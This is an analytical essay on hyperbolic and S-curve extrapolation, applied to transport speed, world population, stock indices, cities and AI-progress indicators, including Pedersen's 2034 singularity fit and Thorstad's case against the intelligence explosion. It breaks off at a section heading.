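The history of transport shows what can happen when successor technologies stop appearing. In 1961 the rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 1961) contains an excerpt with about a dozen data points. People could walk at 4 miles an hour and run at about 10 in 30,000 BCE, and ride a horse at up to 30 by about 2000 BCE. Ships reached about 40 miles an hour by 1800, trains 128 in 1905 and aircraft 500 in the late 1930s. Aircraft reached the speed of sound in 1947 and, on his figures, twice that in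 1952.

Stine's curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, where an exponential is a straight line. It still bent upwards when he reversed the time scale and made that logarithmic too. A hyperbola is straight on such a plot only if the time scale counts back from its singularity date. He concluded that vehicles with people aboard would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too cautious.

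By 1982 the fastest anyone had travelled was about 25,000 miles an hour, on the Apollo flights to the Moon.

Stine thought that all such curves were rising in the same way and would become vertical before 2000. He predicted that one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates by 1981, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reviewed these forecasts on an internet mailing list and found those for speed and energy far off. Sullivan gave Stine credit for foreseeing the growth of computing power. But Stine had thought that computers might have as many circuits as a human brain by 1970, assuming that the brain has four billion, a figure Sullivan called guesswork.

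The speed curve had an apparent success. According to Stine, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew one in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* gives the 1953 air speed record as 1,215 kilometres an hour. Orbital speed is about 23 times that, so the forecast was bold if the Air Force made it as Stine describes.

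There are reasons to discount it a little. Stine told the story after Sputnik had flown, and he says the officers drew the curve to persuade people that space flight was coming. The forecast also came true only if Sputnik, which carried nobody, is counted alongside the piloted aircraft that made up the record up to 1953. Even so, the curve seems to have been useful for several years but useless for thirty, much like the population formula over a longer period.

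Stine himself had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off at a practical limit, and that only a new kind of vehicle kept the overall curve rising. He inferred that a major breakthrough in propulsion must come within twenty years, because the curve could not keep rising without one. This reasoning is backwards, because he needed an independent reason to expect the breakthrough before he could expect the curve to continue, and he had none.

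The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, described the trend curves as lines linking "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". A horse contributes nothing to the design of a locomotive, and a fast aircraft contributes only a little to the design of a rocket. He compared the forecast with athletics, where runners keep breaking records because of better food and training, but nobody expects them to run a mile in a tenth of a second.

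### Five indicators of AI progress

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026), Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolic curves to five indicators of AI progress and obtained a singularity date of Tuesday 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" but explains the method carefully. The paper openly addresses how to decide which series to fit with a hyperbola, a problem that earlier fits left hidden.

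The indicators were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between releases of leading models; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers in the previous twelve months about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI models. Unlike METR's time horizons, none of them measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

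Pedersen rescaled each indicator to run from 0 to 1 and fitted

y(t) = k/(t* − t) + c

where k and c are separate constants for each indicator. The plan was to find the one date t* that suited all five best. This failed, because the fit kept improving as t* moved further into the future. A hyperbola whose singularity is very distant is almost a straight line over the period of the data, and straight lines fitted most of the indicators well. The "best" date was simply the latest one that the computer was allowed to try.

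Pedersen then changed the rule. For each indicator separately, the program tried many values of t* and recorded R², the share of the variation that the curve explains. An indicator had a singularity date only if R² rose to a peak at some finite date and then fell. Indicators for which R² kept rising did not count. R² peaked only for the papers on emergence.

The date therefore depends on one series, the papers. When Pedersen removed that series, the date jumped to the edge of the search range, but removing any other indicator didn't change it. A reader later found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

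He concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating. He interprets 2034 as the date by which the trend must level off or turn into something else, not the date when the number of papers becomes infinite. He calls what is happening a "social singularity", in which people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about AI, and cites layoffs, delayed laws and falling trust as signs that it has begun.

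Pedersen was right to leave four indicators out of the average, since they gave no date. But a peak in R² shows only that a series bends upwards, and many curves that never reach infinity do that. The fitted hyperbola has a ratio of curvature to slope of 2/(t* − t), while for an exponential growing at a rate b the ratio is b. The two match when t* is 2/b years ahead. Fitting a hyperbola to a pure exponential growing at 50% a year would therefore give a "singularity" about four years after the point where the curves match, although the exponential has none. The number of papers might be growing hyperbolically, exponentially or along the early part of an S-curve, and R² would peak in each case.

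The rule also selects whichever series happens to bend most. If each of five independent indicators had a one in ten chance of bending upwards by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41%. Pedersen's 95% confidence interval measures how well t* fits the chosen series but does not account for the selection.

The data for some of the other four were unsuited to producing a date. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100%, and Pedersen notes that MMLU was already close to its ceiling. Copilot had only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable constants can fit them perfectly for any date.

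The price indicator had the opposite problem. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting, because it varied so widely. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth, so the indicator he describes as linear reflects exponential improvement. Text per dollar would have had to grow much faster than that to produce a clear peak. His conclusion that machines are improving at a constant rate is partly a result of how he prepared the data.

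Pedersen's reason to expect a hyperbola is that better AI makes better research tools, which make better AI. This feedback concerns what AI can do, but none of the indicators of ability or price showed a hyperbola. It appeared only in a count of papers containing a fashionable idea. Papers can attract attention and lead to more papers, but only while there are researchers available to write them, and a paper about emergence does not make the next one much quicker to write.

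## The case for rejecting hyperbolic extrapolation

The forecasts of population, razor blades and travel speed failed because growth stopped accelerating. Some critics think forecasters should have expected this, since all growth eventually reaches a limit. Others argue that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect AI to be different. A practical objection is that, in research on forecasting methods, forecasts that assume a trend will weaken have often been more accurate than forecasts that extend it.

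### S-curves that look like explosions

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis (2012) sums up the first view as "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". In his model of growth in competition, rabbits in a fenced field multiply in proportion to their number while grass is plentiful, and more slowly as the field fills up. He applies the same model to epidemics, rumours and sales of new products.

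Early on, an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. If a quantity has reached a fraction u of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is too high by a fraction u/(1 − u). At 5% of the ceiling the difference is about 5%, which noisy data would hide. At 13%, when the ceiling is less than eight times the current level, the difference is 15%, and Modis thinks most people would by then see two different curves. In one of his examples, an exponential fitted total US oil production well from 1859 to 1951, when the total was already about 20% of the way up his S-curve.

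He infers that once a growing quantity has begun to seriously affect society, it can grow by at most a factor of about 14. This relies on his premise that nothing has a serious effect until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. Computer chips are a counterexample. The office computers of 1990 ran on chips with about a million transistors, and the largest chips now have more than 100,000 times as many.

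The argument also has a mathematical gap when critics use it against hyperbolas. A logistic curve's growth rate falls throughout, so its early part can resemble an exponential but not a hyperbola, whose growth rate rises. No single logistic curve can reproduce the growth rate of world population, which rose, with interruptions, for more than two centuries before the 1960s.

To explain such a rise, Modis needs a succession of S-curves, in which each new technology takes off as the last one levels off. He argues that a larger S-curve bounds the whole succession, and that the small curves follow one another faster as the large one nears its ceiling. On this theory, if a computer manufacturer's product names change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind the products is about 87% exhausted. The shrinking intervals would then be a sign that growth is ending, rather than the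 start of a take-off, as someone fitting a hyperbola would conclude, and razor blades fit this interpretation quite well.

Ray Kurzweil replied to Modis's chapter in the same volume. He had already said that each technology follows an S-curve, and his claim was about the succession of technologies. Computation per dollar had passed through several of them and was still accelerating, and he estimated that physics allowed a further improvement of trillions of times. Both men accept a final ceiling but disagree about how far away it is. Modis expects computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10^50 operations a second. That still allows up to 10^25 operations a second, hundreds of millions of times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2012.

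S-curve forecasts also have a mixed record. Modis fitted one to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited growth, and correctly predicted that they would level off in the 1990s at a little over 2% of all deaths. But he also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33% of the population for some years, and it passed that level without stopping. He expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to increase less than eightfold after 2012, when Intel's largest had about 3 billion. That implied a limit of about 25 billion, but by 2022 the largest chips had 114 billion.

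Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, explains one reason for such misses. Fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, so he runs several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even then, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He also says that a forecaster needs good reasons to expect an S-curve, ideally something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. A hyperbola needs a mechanism to support it too, so a forecaster who rejects one for lacking a mechanism can't then assume an S-curve without the same support.

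### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis's most ambitious forecast concerns the pace of change in general. For a 2002 article, he collected 302 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and grouped them into 28 clusters. He acknowledges that these data are weak. Only 12 of his 15 timelines were independent. One came without dates, which he supplied himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

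He had no direct measure of change, so he constructed one. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change that a milestone brings is then

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the time to the next milestone. For example, 316 years separate the Renaissance from the Industrial Revolution, and 45 years separate the cluster containing nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor from the Internet. The later cluster therefore counts for seven times as much change as the Renaissance.

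Modis plotted change against each milestone's number in the sequence, not its date, and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives a logistic's growth at each step. The logistic was half complete at the 28th milestone, which he places in 1990. On this curve, change was fastest around then, and later milestones would arrive further and further apart.

The exponential becomes a hyperbola when plotted against calendar dates. Each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each gap is slightly less than half as long as the one before. On this fit, change would have become infinite around 2022. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola directly to nearly the same list and found a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year, where t is the calendar year, with an R² of 0.999.

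The table gives the dates from both of Modis's original fits and from a new one that he published in 2025.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit | Logistic fit of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, treated as observed) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

The exponential fit also predicted a fifth milestone in 2021. Modis checked the forecasts, found that none of the five milestones had appeared, and concluded that the logistic was right. The exponential clearly failed, since nobody could find an unlimited number of breakthroughs as important as the Internet by 2022.

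Modis's own logistic curve has done better than the exponential, but not well. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years before the logistic date and 14 years after the exponential one. Modis had earlier suggested AI as part of the 2033 milestone, so he was right about what the next milestone would be. But it came 28 years after the Internet instead of the predicted 38, and the gap before the Internet was 45 years. By his own formula, the Internet brought roughly 60% more change than the milestone before it, so change was still speeding up at the last point he can measure.

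The new fit also moves the peak to about 2016, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI and a quarter of a century later than before. In 2002, 2022 and 2025, he placed the world at or near the top of the curve. He regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones, but a peak that moves so far after one new observation was never well determined. The forecast that change will slow is still untested, and a milestone well before 2050 would count against it.

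The tests depend on what counts as a milestone, and so far the forecaster has decided that. In the 2025 list, 25 of the 128 entries came from ChatGPT, and Modis checked and edited them. Someone who expected a singularity could list several AI advances separately and get a different result.

Any such list may also be biased, since people remember recent events better than old ones. When an acquaintance told Modis that Facebook was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. He concedes that this bias alone could explain the crowding of recent milestones. Korotayev, in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic pattern but attributes most of the pattern to real acceleration. The R² of 0.999 does little to settle which explanation is right. The gaps between milestones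 shrink by a factor of about a hundred million, and no gap can be longer than the time since it began, so almost any list that thins out steadily into the past will lie close to a hyperbola.

Korotayev himself reads 2029, the year in which the hyperbola reaches infinity, as an inflection point after which development slows. One can therefore accept a hyperbola as a description of the past and still reject it as a forecast.

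### Thorstad's doubts about runaway intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the narrower claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that they might reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts the accelerating growth afterwards. In one model of such growth, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

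Thorstad argues that such growth would be so unusual that it needs unusually strong evidence. A defender can answer that world population grew roughly hyperbolically for centuries. That precedent makes hyperbolic growth less strange, but it doesn't show that the growth can last long enough to produce a thousandfold increase. Such an increase takes ten doublings, and population doubled only about five times over the whole record used in 1960.

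Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. This has happened even in computing, where keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Better researchers don't solve the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for them too. Defenders, such as Davidson and colleagues, accept this and include it in their models. Even a small increase in difficulty becomes large over many rounds of improvement, as Thorstad says, but the extra research done by AI also compounds, so the argument can't be settled without measuring both.

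He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Making the nine-tenths a hundred times faster already makes the whole process 9.2 times faster, so speeding them up further adds little. This is a strong objection to an infinite rate of progress but a weaker one to a large burst, since research that ran ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year. Engineers would also have good reason to work on the bottlenecks.

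Physical limits are another obstacle. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool and factories more expensive. However, the size of transistors doesn't limit software in the same way. Kurzweil's reply to Modis cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This is one favourable example, and algorithms must have limits too, but it shows that hardware limits need not be the first to slow progress.

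Thorstad's most interesting objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly with computing power, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

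Whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured in human working time. However, exponential growth on one scale is still not hyperbolic growth.

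Thorstad then turns to two arguments for accelerating growth. In the first, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who differed relatively little from an average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad seems right to reply that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it can't show the relationship holds through repeated rounds of improvement.

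Bostrom's argument has an equation. The rate at which intelligence, I, grows equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work, effort is proportional to I, and constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom gets a hyperbola by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that

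dI/dt = cI/(1/I) = cI²

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation with p = 2. His support for the assumption is that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, and that capacity isn't intelligence.

The eighteenfold rise in effort weakens the case for hyperbolic growth less than he suggests. That figure measures effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. If transistor counts double every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 160,000. Putting this into Bostrom's equation lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

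The reply that capacity isn't intelligence is much more damaging. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. Then the effort needed for each step has risen eighteenfold, so recalcitrance is rising and the equation gives slower-than-exponential growth. Whether the history of chips supports an explosion or rules one out depends on how one converts transistors into intelligence, and neither philosopher has a measured conversion.

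Thorstad claims that advocates of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not met their burden of proof, but he doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. He accepts that growth may accelerate for a while. His objections are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude.

### Whether forecasters should damp the trend

Forecasting researchers have tested many methods on thousands of real series by hiding the latest data and comparing the predictions with them. A standard method estimates the current level and the current yearly change, then extends the change in a straight line. The damped version multiplies each further year's change by a constant φ between 0 and 1. The total change forecast for h years ahead is

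b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where b is the current yearly change. With φ = 0.9, the forecast change after six years is 4.2b instead of 6b, and it never exceeds 9b.

Damping a trend usually makes forecasts more accurate. In the 2018 M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, the average percentage error was 13.8% with a straight trend and 12.7% with a damped one, a reduction of about 8%. In *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), Green, Armstrong and Graefe recommend conservative forecasts in general and estimate that a single violation of their rule increases error by 44%. That figure covers all kinds of violation, not just undamped trends, and some commentators deny that the rule applies everywhere.

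These results don't transfer easily to long-run technology forecasts. The competitions mostly used business and economic series, tested forecasts of yearly data only six years ahead, and compared damping with a straight line rather than a hyperbola. For an exponential trend, the nearest equivalent is to damp the growth rate. Mild damping (φ = 0.98) makes little difference over six years but a large one over fifty. If someone had applied it in 1972 to a transistor count of 3,500 that was doubling every two years, the forecast for 2022 would have been about 170 million transistors per chip. The actual figure was 114 billion, more than 600 times as high.

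Transistors are a famous success, so they are an unfair test of cautious forecasting. World population is a better test because its hyperbolic forecast failed. The table starts from the 1960 population and extends the 1950s average growth rate of 1.82% a year, with and without the same mild damping. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Actual | Damped exponential | Exponential | 1960 hyperbola |
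|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 3.62 | 3.31 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.06 | 4.35 | 4.01 |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 4.53 | 5.21 | 5.10 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 5.74 | 9.50 | 53.8 |

The plain exponential was closest at every date. Damping would have made the forecast less accurate, but by 2023 the hyperbola's error was far larger. Even in the three decades when the 1960 formula seemed to be working, it was less accurate than assuming constant growth, partly because it started from too low a figure in 1960. A single case can't settle which method is best, but this one suggests that the useful lesson from the competitions is to distrust acceleration, and that technology forecasters have less reason to assume a slowdown.

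### A ceiling without a date

Scott Alexander gives the main reply to all arguments from S-curves (sigmoids) in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that forecasters can't infer from this when the levelling will begin, and that people who make the S-curve argument tend to assume it is about to.

He gives several examples of forecasters who made this mistake. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that the fall in birth rates would slow, but in many countries it continued at the same pace. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, and it did not. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released was well above it.

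Alexander says the best way to find the turning point is to understand the process. An engineer who knows how a particular kind of jet engine works can calculate its top speed, and an economist can judge whether anyone will pay for a faster kind. Where nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it survives another s years is T/(T + s). He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old and, by this rule, had a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years.

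Lindy's law is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must be about to level off because everything does, but it's much less helpful to a hyperbolic forecaster. It gives the 1960 population trend, with nearly two thousand years of data behind it, a 97% chance of lasting another 66 years. Those 66 years take the fitted curve almost to the date at which it becomes infinite. The rule can't be right for a trend that requires infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Counting doublings instead of years gives a more sensible result, an even chance of five more, but the rule provides no basis for choosing which to count.

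Alexander and Thorstad also put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Alexander wants anyone who predicts a ceiling below some level of AI ability to explain what will cause it, while Thorstad wants anyone who predicts prolonged acceleration to explain what will sustain it. Both demands are reasonable because each applies to a specific claim about the future. A forecaster who makes neither claim can expect growth to continue at about its recent rate, with wide margins of error in both directions.

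The arguments for rejection therefore show that no physical quantity, such as people, energy or transistors, grows hyperbolically forever. A curve fitted to one of them must fail before its singularity date, and we can't tell from a good fit how long before. But the curve may still be useful until it fails. To rule that out, critics would have to show that a hyperbola never predicts better than an exponential over any worthwhile period, even when a known feedback is speeding up growth. The population record supports them in one famous case, but none of their general arguments shows that the same is true in every other case.

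## The case for confining the model to a limited range

Ord defends hyperbolic models of AI by arguing that it is fine for a model to have "a finite domain of applicability". A forecast that applies the growth equation far outside the range of sizes where it holds is flawed, but the equation may still be sound within that range.

Ord thinks a hyperbolic model used over a limited range should fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves, such as exponentials, and should explain why growth is speeding up. He expects a hyperbola to stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. Hyperbolic growth is very fast just before it ends, so a curve that holds for only a few more years might still cover growth of several factors of ten.

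Physicists treat a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model must break down, because some effect it leaves out has to take over. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the example of a coin spinning on a table. The coin goes round faster and faster as it settles, and in theory it completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. In practice, friction and air drag stop it abruptly. The equation describes the acceleration correctly until very near the end. But physicists can spin the coin again and measure how near the end the equation holds, which nobody can do with world population.

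### How much room there is below the ceiling

The usefulness of a confined hyperbola depends mostly on how far the quantity is from its ceiling. To see this, take the hyperbola from the worked example at the start and add a ceiling K:

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K)

The quantity starts at 1 and time is in years. Integrating as before gives the time needed to reach any level A:

t = 10(1 − 1/A) + (10/K) ln[A(K − 1)/(K − A)]

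The first term is the time the pure hyperbola takes, and the second is the delay the ceiling causes. If the ceiling is 1,000, the quantity reaches 100 after 9.95 years, 17 days later than on the pure hyperbola (9.90 years). If the ceiling is 3, the quantity reaches 2 after about 9.6 years, and the pure hyperbola's forecast of 5 years is too far off to be useful.

The table shows how long the quantity takes to reach half its ceiling. The two forecasts leave out the ceiling and start at 10% growth a year.

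| Ceiling | Half the ceiling | Years taken | Hyperbolic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.64 | 3.33 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.20 | 8.00 | 16.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 10.26 | 9.80 | 39.12 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10.05 | 9.98 | 62.15 |

With a ceiling of 3, the exponential forecasts better than the hyperbola, even when the forecaster measures the true starting rate, which is only 6.7% a year because the ceiling is already slowing growth. At that rate, the exponential reaches 2 after 10.4 years and the hyperbola after 7.5, while the correct time is 9.6 years. With a ceiling of 10 or more, the hyperbola is far better, and with a ceiling of 1,000 the exponential is wrong by half a century.

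A ceiling K reduces the growth rate at level A by the fraction A/K. A forecaster who can tolerate a growth rate that is about 10% too high can therefore use the hyperbola up to a tenth of the ceiling. Starting from a level of 1, that allows nearly seven doublings if the ceiling is 1,000 but none if the ceiling is 3, because 1 is already more than a tenth of 3.

Early data contain the least information about the ceiling in the cases where the hyperbola works best. A ceiling 1,000 times the starting level slows the initial growth rate by a tenth of a percent, which no real measurement would detect. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from something else, such as the physics of a device or the size of a market.

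The population forecast of 1960 resembles the low-ceiling case. If world population levels off at around 10 billion, the 3 billion people alive in 1960 were already 30% of that. Growth slowed because families got smaller, so a ceiling describes the slowdown only roughly. Hyperbolic growth can also end well below any ceiling if something limits its speed, such as a minimum time for each pass around the feedback loop.

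### A change of regime around 2052

The physicists Johansen and Sornette had studied sudden breaks in stressed materials and stock markets. They read the singularity date of a growth curve as a warning of a similar break, an abrupt change to a different kind of growth.

They begin with a logistic equation whose ceiling rises as the population does, because people invent ways to support more people:

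dN/dt = cN(K − N)

Here N is population and c is a constant. If K grows in proportion to N^δ, with δ above 1, K soon far exceeds N, and the subtracted N becomes negligible. The remaining term is proportional to N^(1+δ), which gives the growth equation with p = 1 + δ.

A hyperbolic curve fitted to United Nations population estimates for the years 0 to 1998 gave a singularity date of 2078. Adding oscillations that become shorter as the date approaches made the fit about four times as close and moved the date to 2056, but this version has seven adjustable constants and few data points to constrain them.

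To check the date, they repeated the second fit on eight versions of the data, most of which left out some of the earliest or latest estimates. Seven versions gave 2052, give or take ten years. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different result. That is a serious weakness, because a forecaster using the same method in 1970 would not have reached the same answer.

Similar dates came from world economic output and from share prices, including 2053 for the Dow Jones index of US shares. (Their Dow series came from the Foundation for the Study of Cycles, which had extended the index back to 1790.) Johansen and Sornette explain the agreement by feedback between the quantities. In one version population is constant, and technology T and capital C help each other to grow:

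dT/dt = bT^m C^n

dC/dt = aT^(1−α) C^α

The constant α is between 0 and 1. If capital stays fixed, technology reaches infinity in a finite time only when m is above 1. If both can grow, it is enough for m + n to be above 1, because better technology produces more capital, which in turn pays for more research. This is a plausible reason for the economy and technology to accelerate together. But the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the fits to the Dow had constants outside the range that the researchers considered reasonable, and they discarded those fits.

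They are vague about what the change of regime would be. Their suggestions include a severe recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and a pause followed by a new acceleration as people settle other planets.

Johansen and Sornette did, however, publish figures for the years before the date, so part of their work can be tested. Their curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, up from about 11,000 at the start of 2000. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600. On 2 December 2026 it closed at 51,257, about half the forecast, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Exponential growth at 6% a year, the average return on shares that they quote for 1889 to 1978, would have taken the index to about 53,000, which is much closer. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the return on shares is not the same as the growth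 of an index.

The paper's population curves also did badly. With the published rounded constants, the simple curve gives about 12.5 billion people for November 2026 and the oscillating one about 14 billion. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion. Extending the 1980s growth rate from the 1997 population of 5.8 billion would have given a forecast of just under 10 billion.

Johansen and Sornette warned that their extrapolation would become unreliable close to the singularity. But 2026 is 27 years before the singularity date they gave for the Dow, and they didn't specify an earlier point at which readers should stop trusting the curve.

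### Cities that have to keep innovating

Johansen and Sornette thought that no ordinary new technology could prevent the change of regime, because new technology drives the curve towards it. Researchers who studied cities concluded instead that a big enough innovation can restart growth on a new curve. The review *An intriguing take on complexity* points out that the physicist Geoffrey West uses the 2001 paper in his book *Scale* to argue that cities can't sustain explosive growth.

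West had already worked on the theory with Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They compared cities in the United States, China and Europe and found that many totals depend on population in the same way:

Y = Y0 N^β

Y is the total, N is the city's population, and Y0 and β are constants. For roads and petrol stations β is about 0.8, so a city with twice the population has less than twice as many. For jobs and homes it is about 1. For wages, patents and serious crimes it is between 1.1 and 1.3. For new patents in the US in 2001, β was 1.27, so a city with twice the population tended to have about 2.4 times as many.

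To get from these totals to growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city spends its resources in two ways. It maintains the people it has, at a cost of R per person per year, and it adds new ones, at a cost of E each. This gives

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, the city follows an S-curve and stops growing. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city produces more per person than R, growth is faster than exponential and the population becomes infinite on a finite date. When upkeep takes only a small share of resources, the time left is roughly

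t* = N^(1−β) × E/((β − 1)Y0)

A real city runs out of resources before the curve reaches infinity. On this theory, the city then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new curve that reaches infinity at a later date. A larger city has less time before that date, so each innovation has to come sooner than the last. With β = 1.1, a tenfold increase in population shortens the time by about a fifth.

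Bettencourt and colleagues put the time at about 50 years for a city of a million people, but this figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate. Their approximation omits the ratio R/Y0, in effect assuming it is 1, and uses β = 1.1. With β = 1.2, their typical figure for wealth and innovation, the same calculation gives about six years.

The evidence for repeated cycles comes from New York, where population growth accelerated several times, with brief slowdowns in between. Each period of acceleration was shorter than the one before. Their lengths fit the theory with β = 1.09, close to the 1.12 that Bettencourt and colleagues found for US wages. This agreement supports the theory because the two values came from different data. But the evidence covers only a handful of cycles in one city, and somebody had to decide where each cycle began. The values of β for wages and patents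 also come from comparing different cities at about the same time, which doesn't show that a single city follows the same rule as it grows.

A later paper, *Why are large cities faster?* (2008), estimates that the cycles have become shorter than a human lifetime. The Santa Fe Institute, where West works, quotes him as saying that people would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year. The equation supports his claim only for some values of β. With β = 1.1, a city would have to become about 10^17 times larger for the cycle to shorten from 50 years to one.

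### Whether such a forecast can be wrong

Once a forecaster says that the curve will fail somewhere before its endpoint, it becomes hard to say what would refute the forecast. World population growth peaked around 1970, roughly 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's date. They took this as a sign that the change of regime had begun. Real systems round off their singularities, they argued, and 80 years is only 4% of a record that covers two thousand. (Von Foerster and colleagues had used the same percentage to make their own extrapolation look short.)

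Johansen and Sornette say the slowdown in growth after 1970 is compatible with the theory, but continued acceleration would have supported it too, so very little could count against it. Measuring how early the slowdown came as a share of the length of the record makes the problem worse, because with four thousand years of data, a slowdown 160 years early would have passed the same test.

The theory of cities is open to a similar objection. If a city's growth picks up again, a supporter can say that a major innovation must have occurred, and if the city stagnates, the supporter can say that none did. To test the theory, someone would have to list the innovations and their dates without looking at the population figures.

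*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* goes further and rejects using the date even as a warning. The equations contain nothing about resources or other limits, so the singularity date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". The ceiling calculation confirms this for a simple case. The underlying hyperbola reaches infinity after ten years whether the ceiling is 3 or 1,000, but it is misleading from the start with a ceiling of 3 and works for more than nine years with a ceiling of 1,000. The paper also warns that a date can look right by accident. One curve for output per person had its singularity in 2005, three years before the 2008 financial crisis.

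The date could still serve as a deadline, since no real quantity can follow the curve past it, but only if forecasters don't refit the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues, with population data up to 1958, got 2026. Johansen and Sornette, with data up to 1999, got 2052. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, with data up to 2020, gives 2084. The methods differ, but slower growth pushes the fitted date later, and a forecaster who keeps refitting will never reach that date.

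The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses t* to predict a change without saying what will change or how far from t* it will happen, but not against a forecaster who says in advance where the curve should hold and what should happen there.

### Making a confined forecast testable

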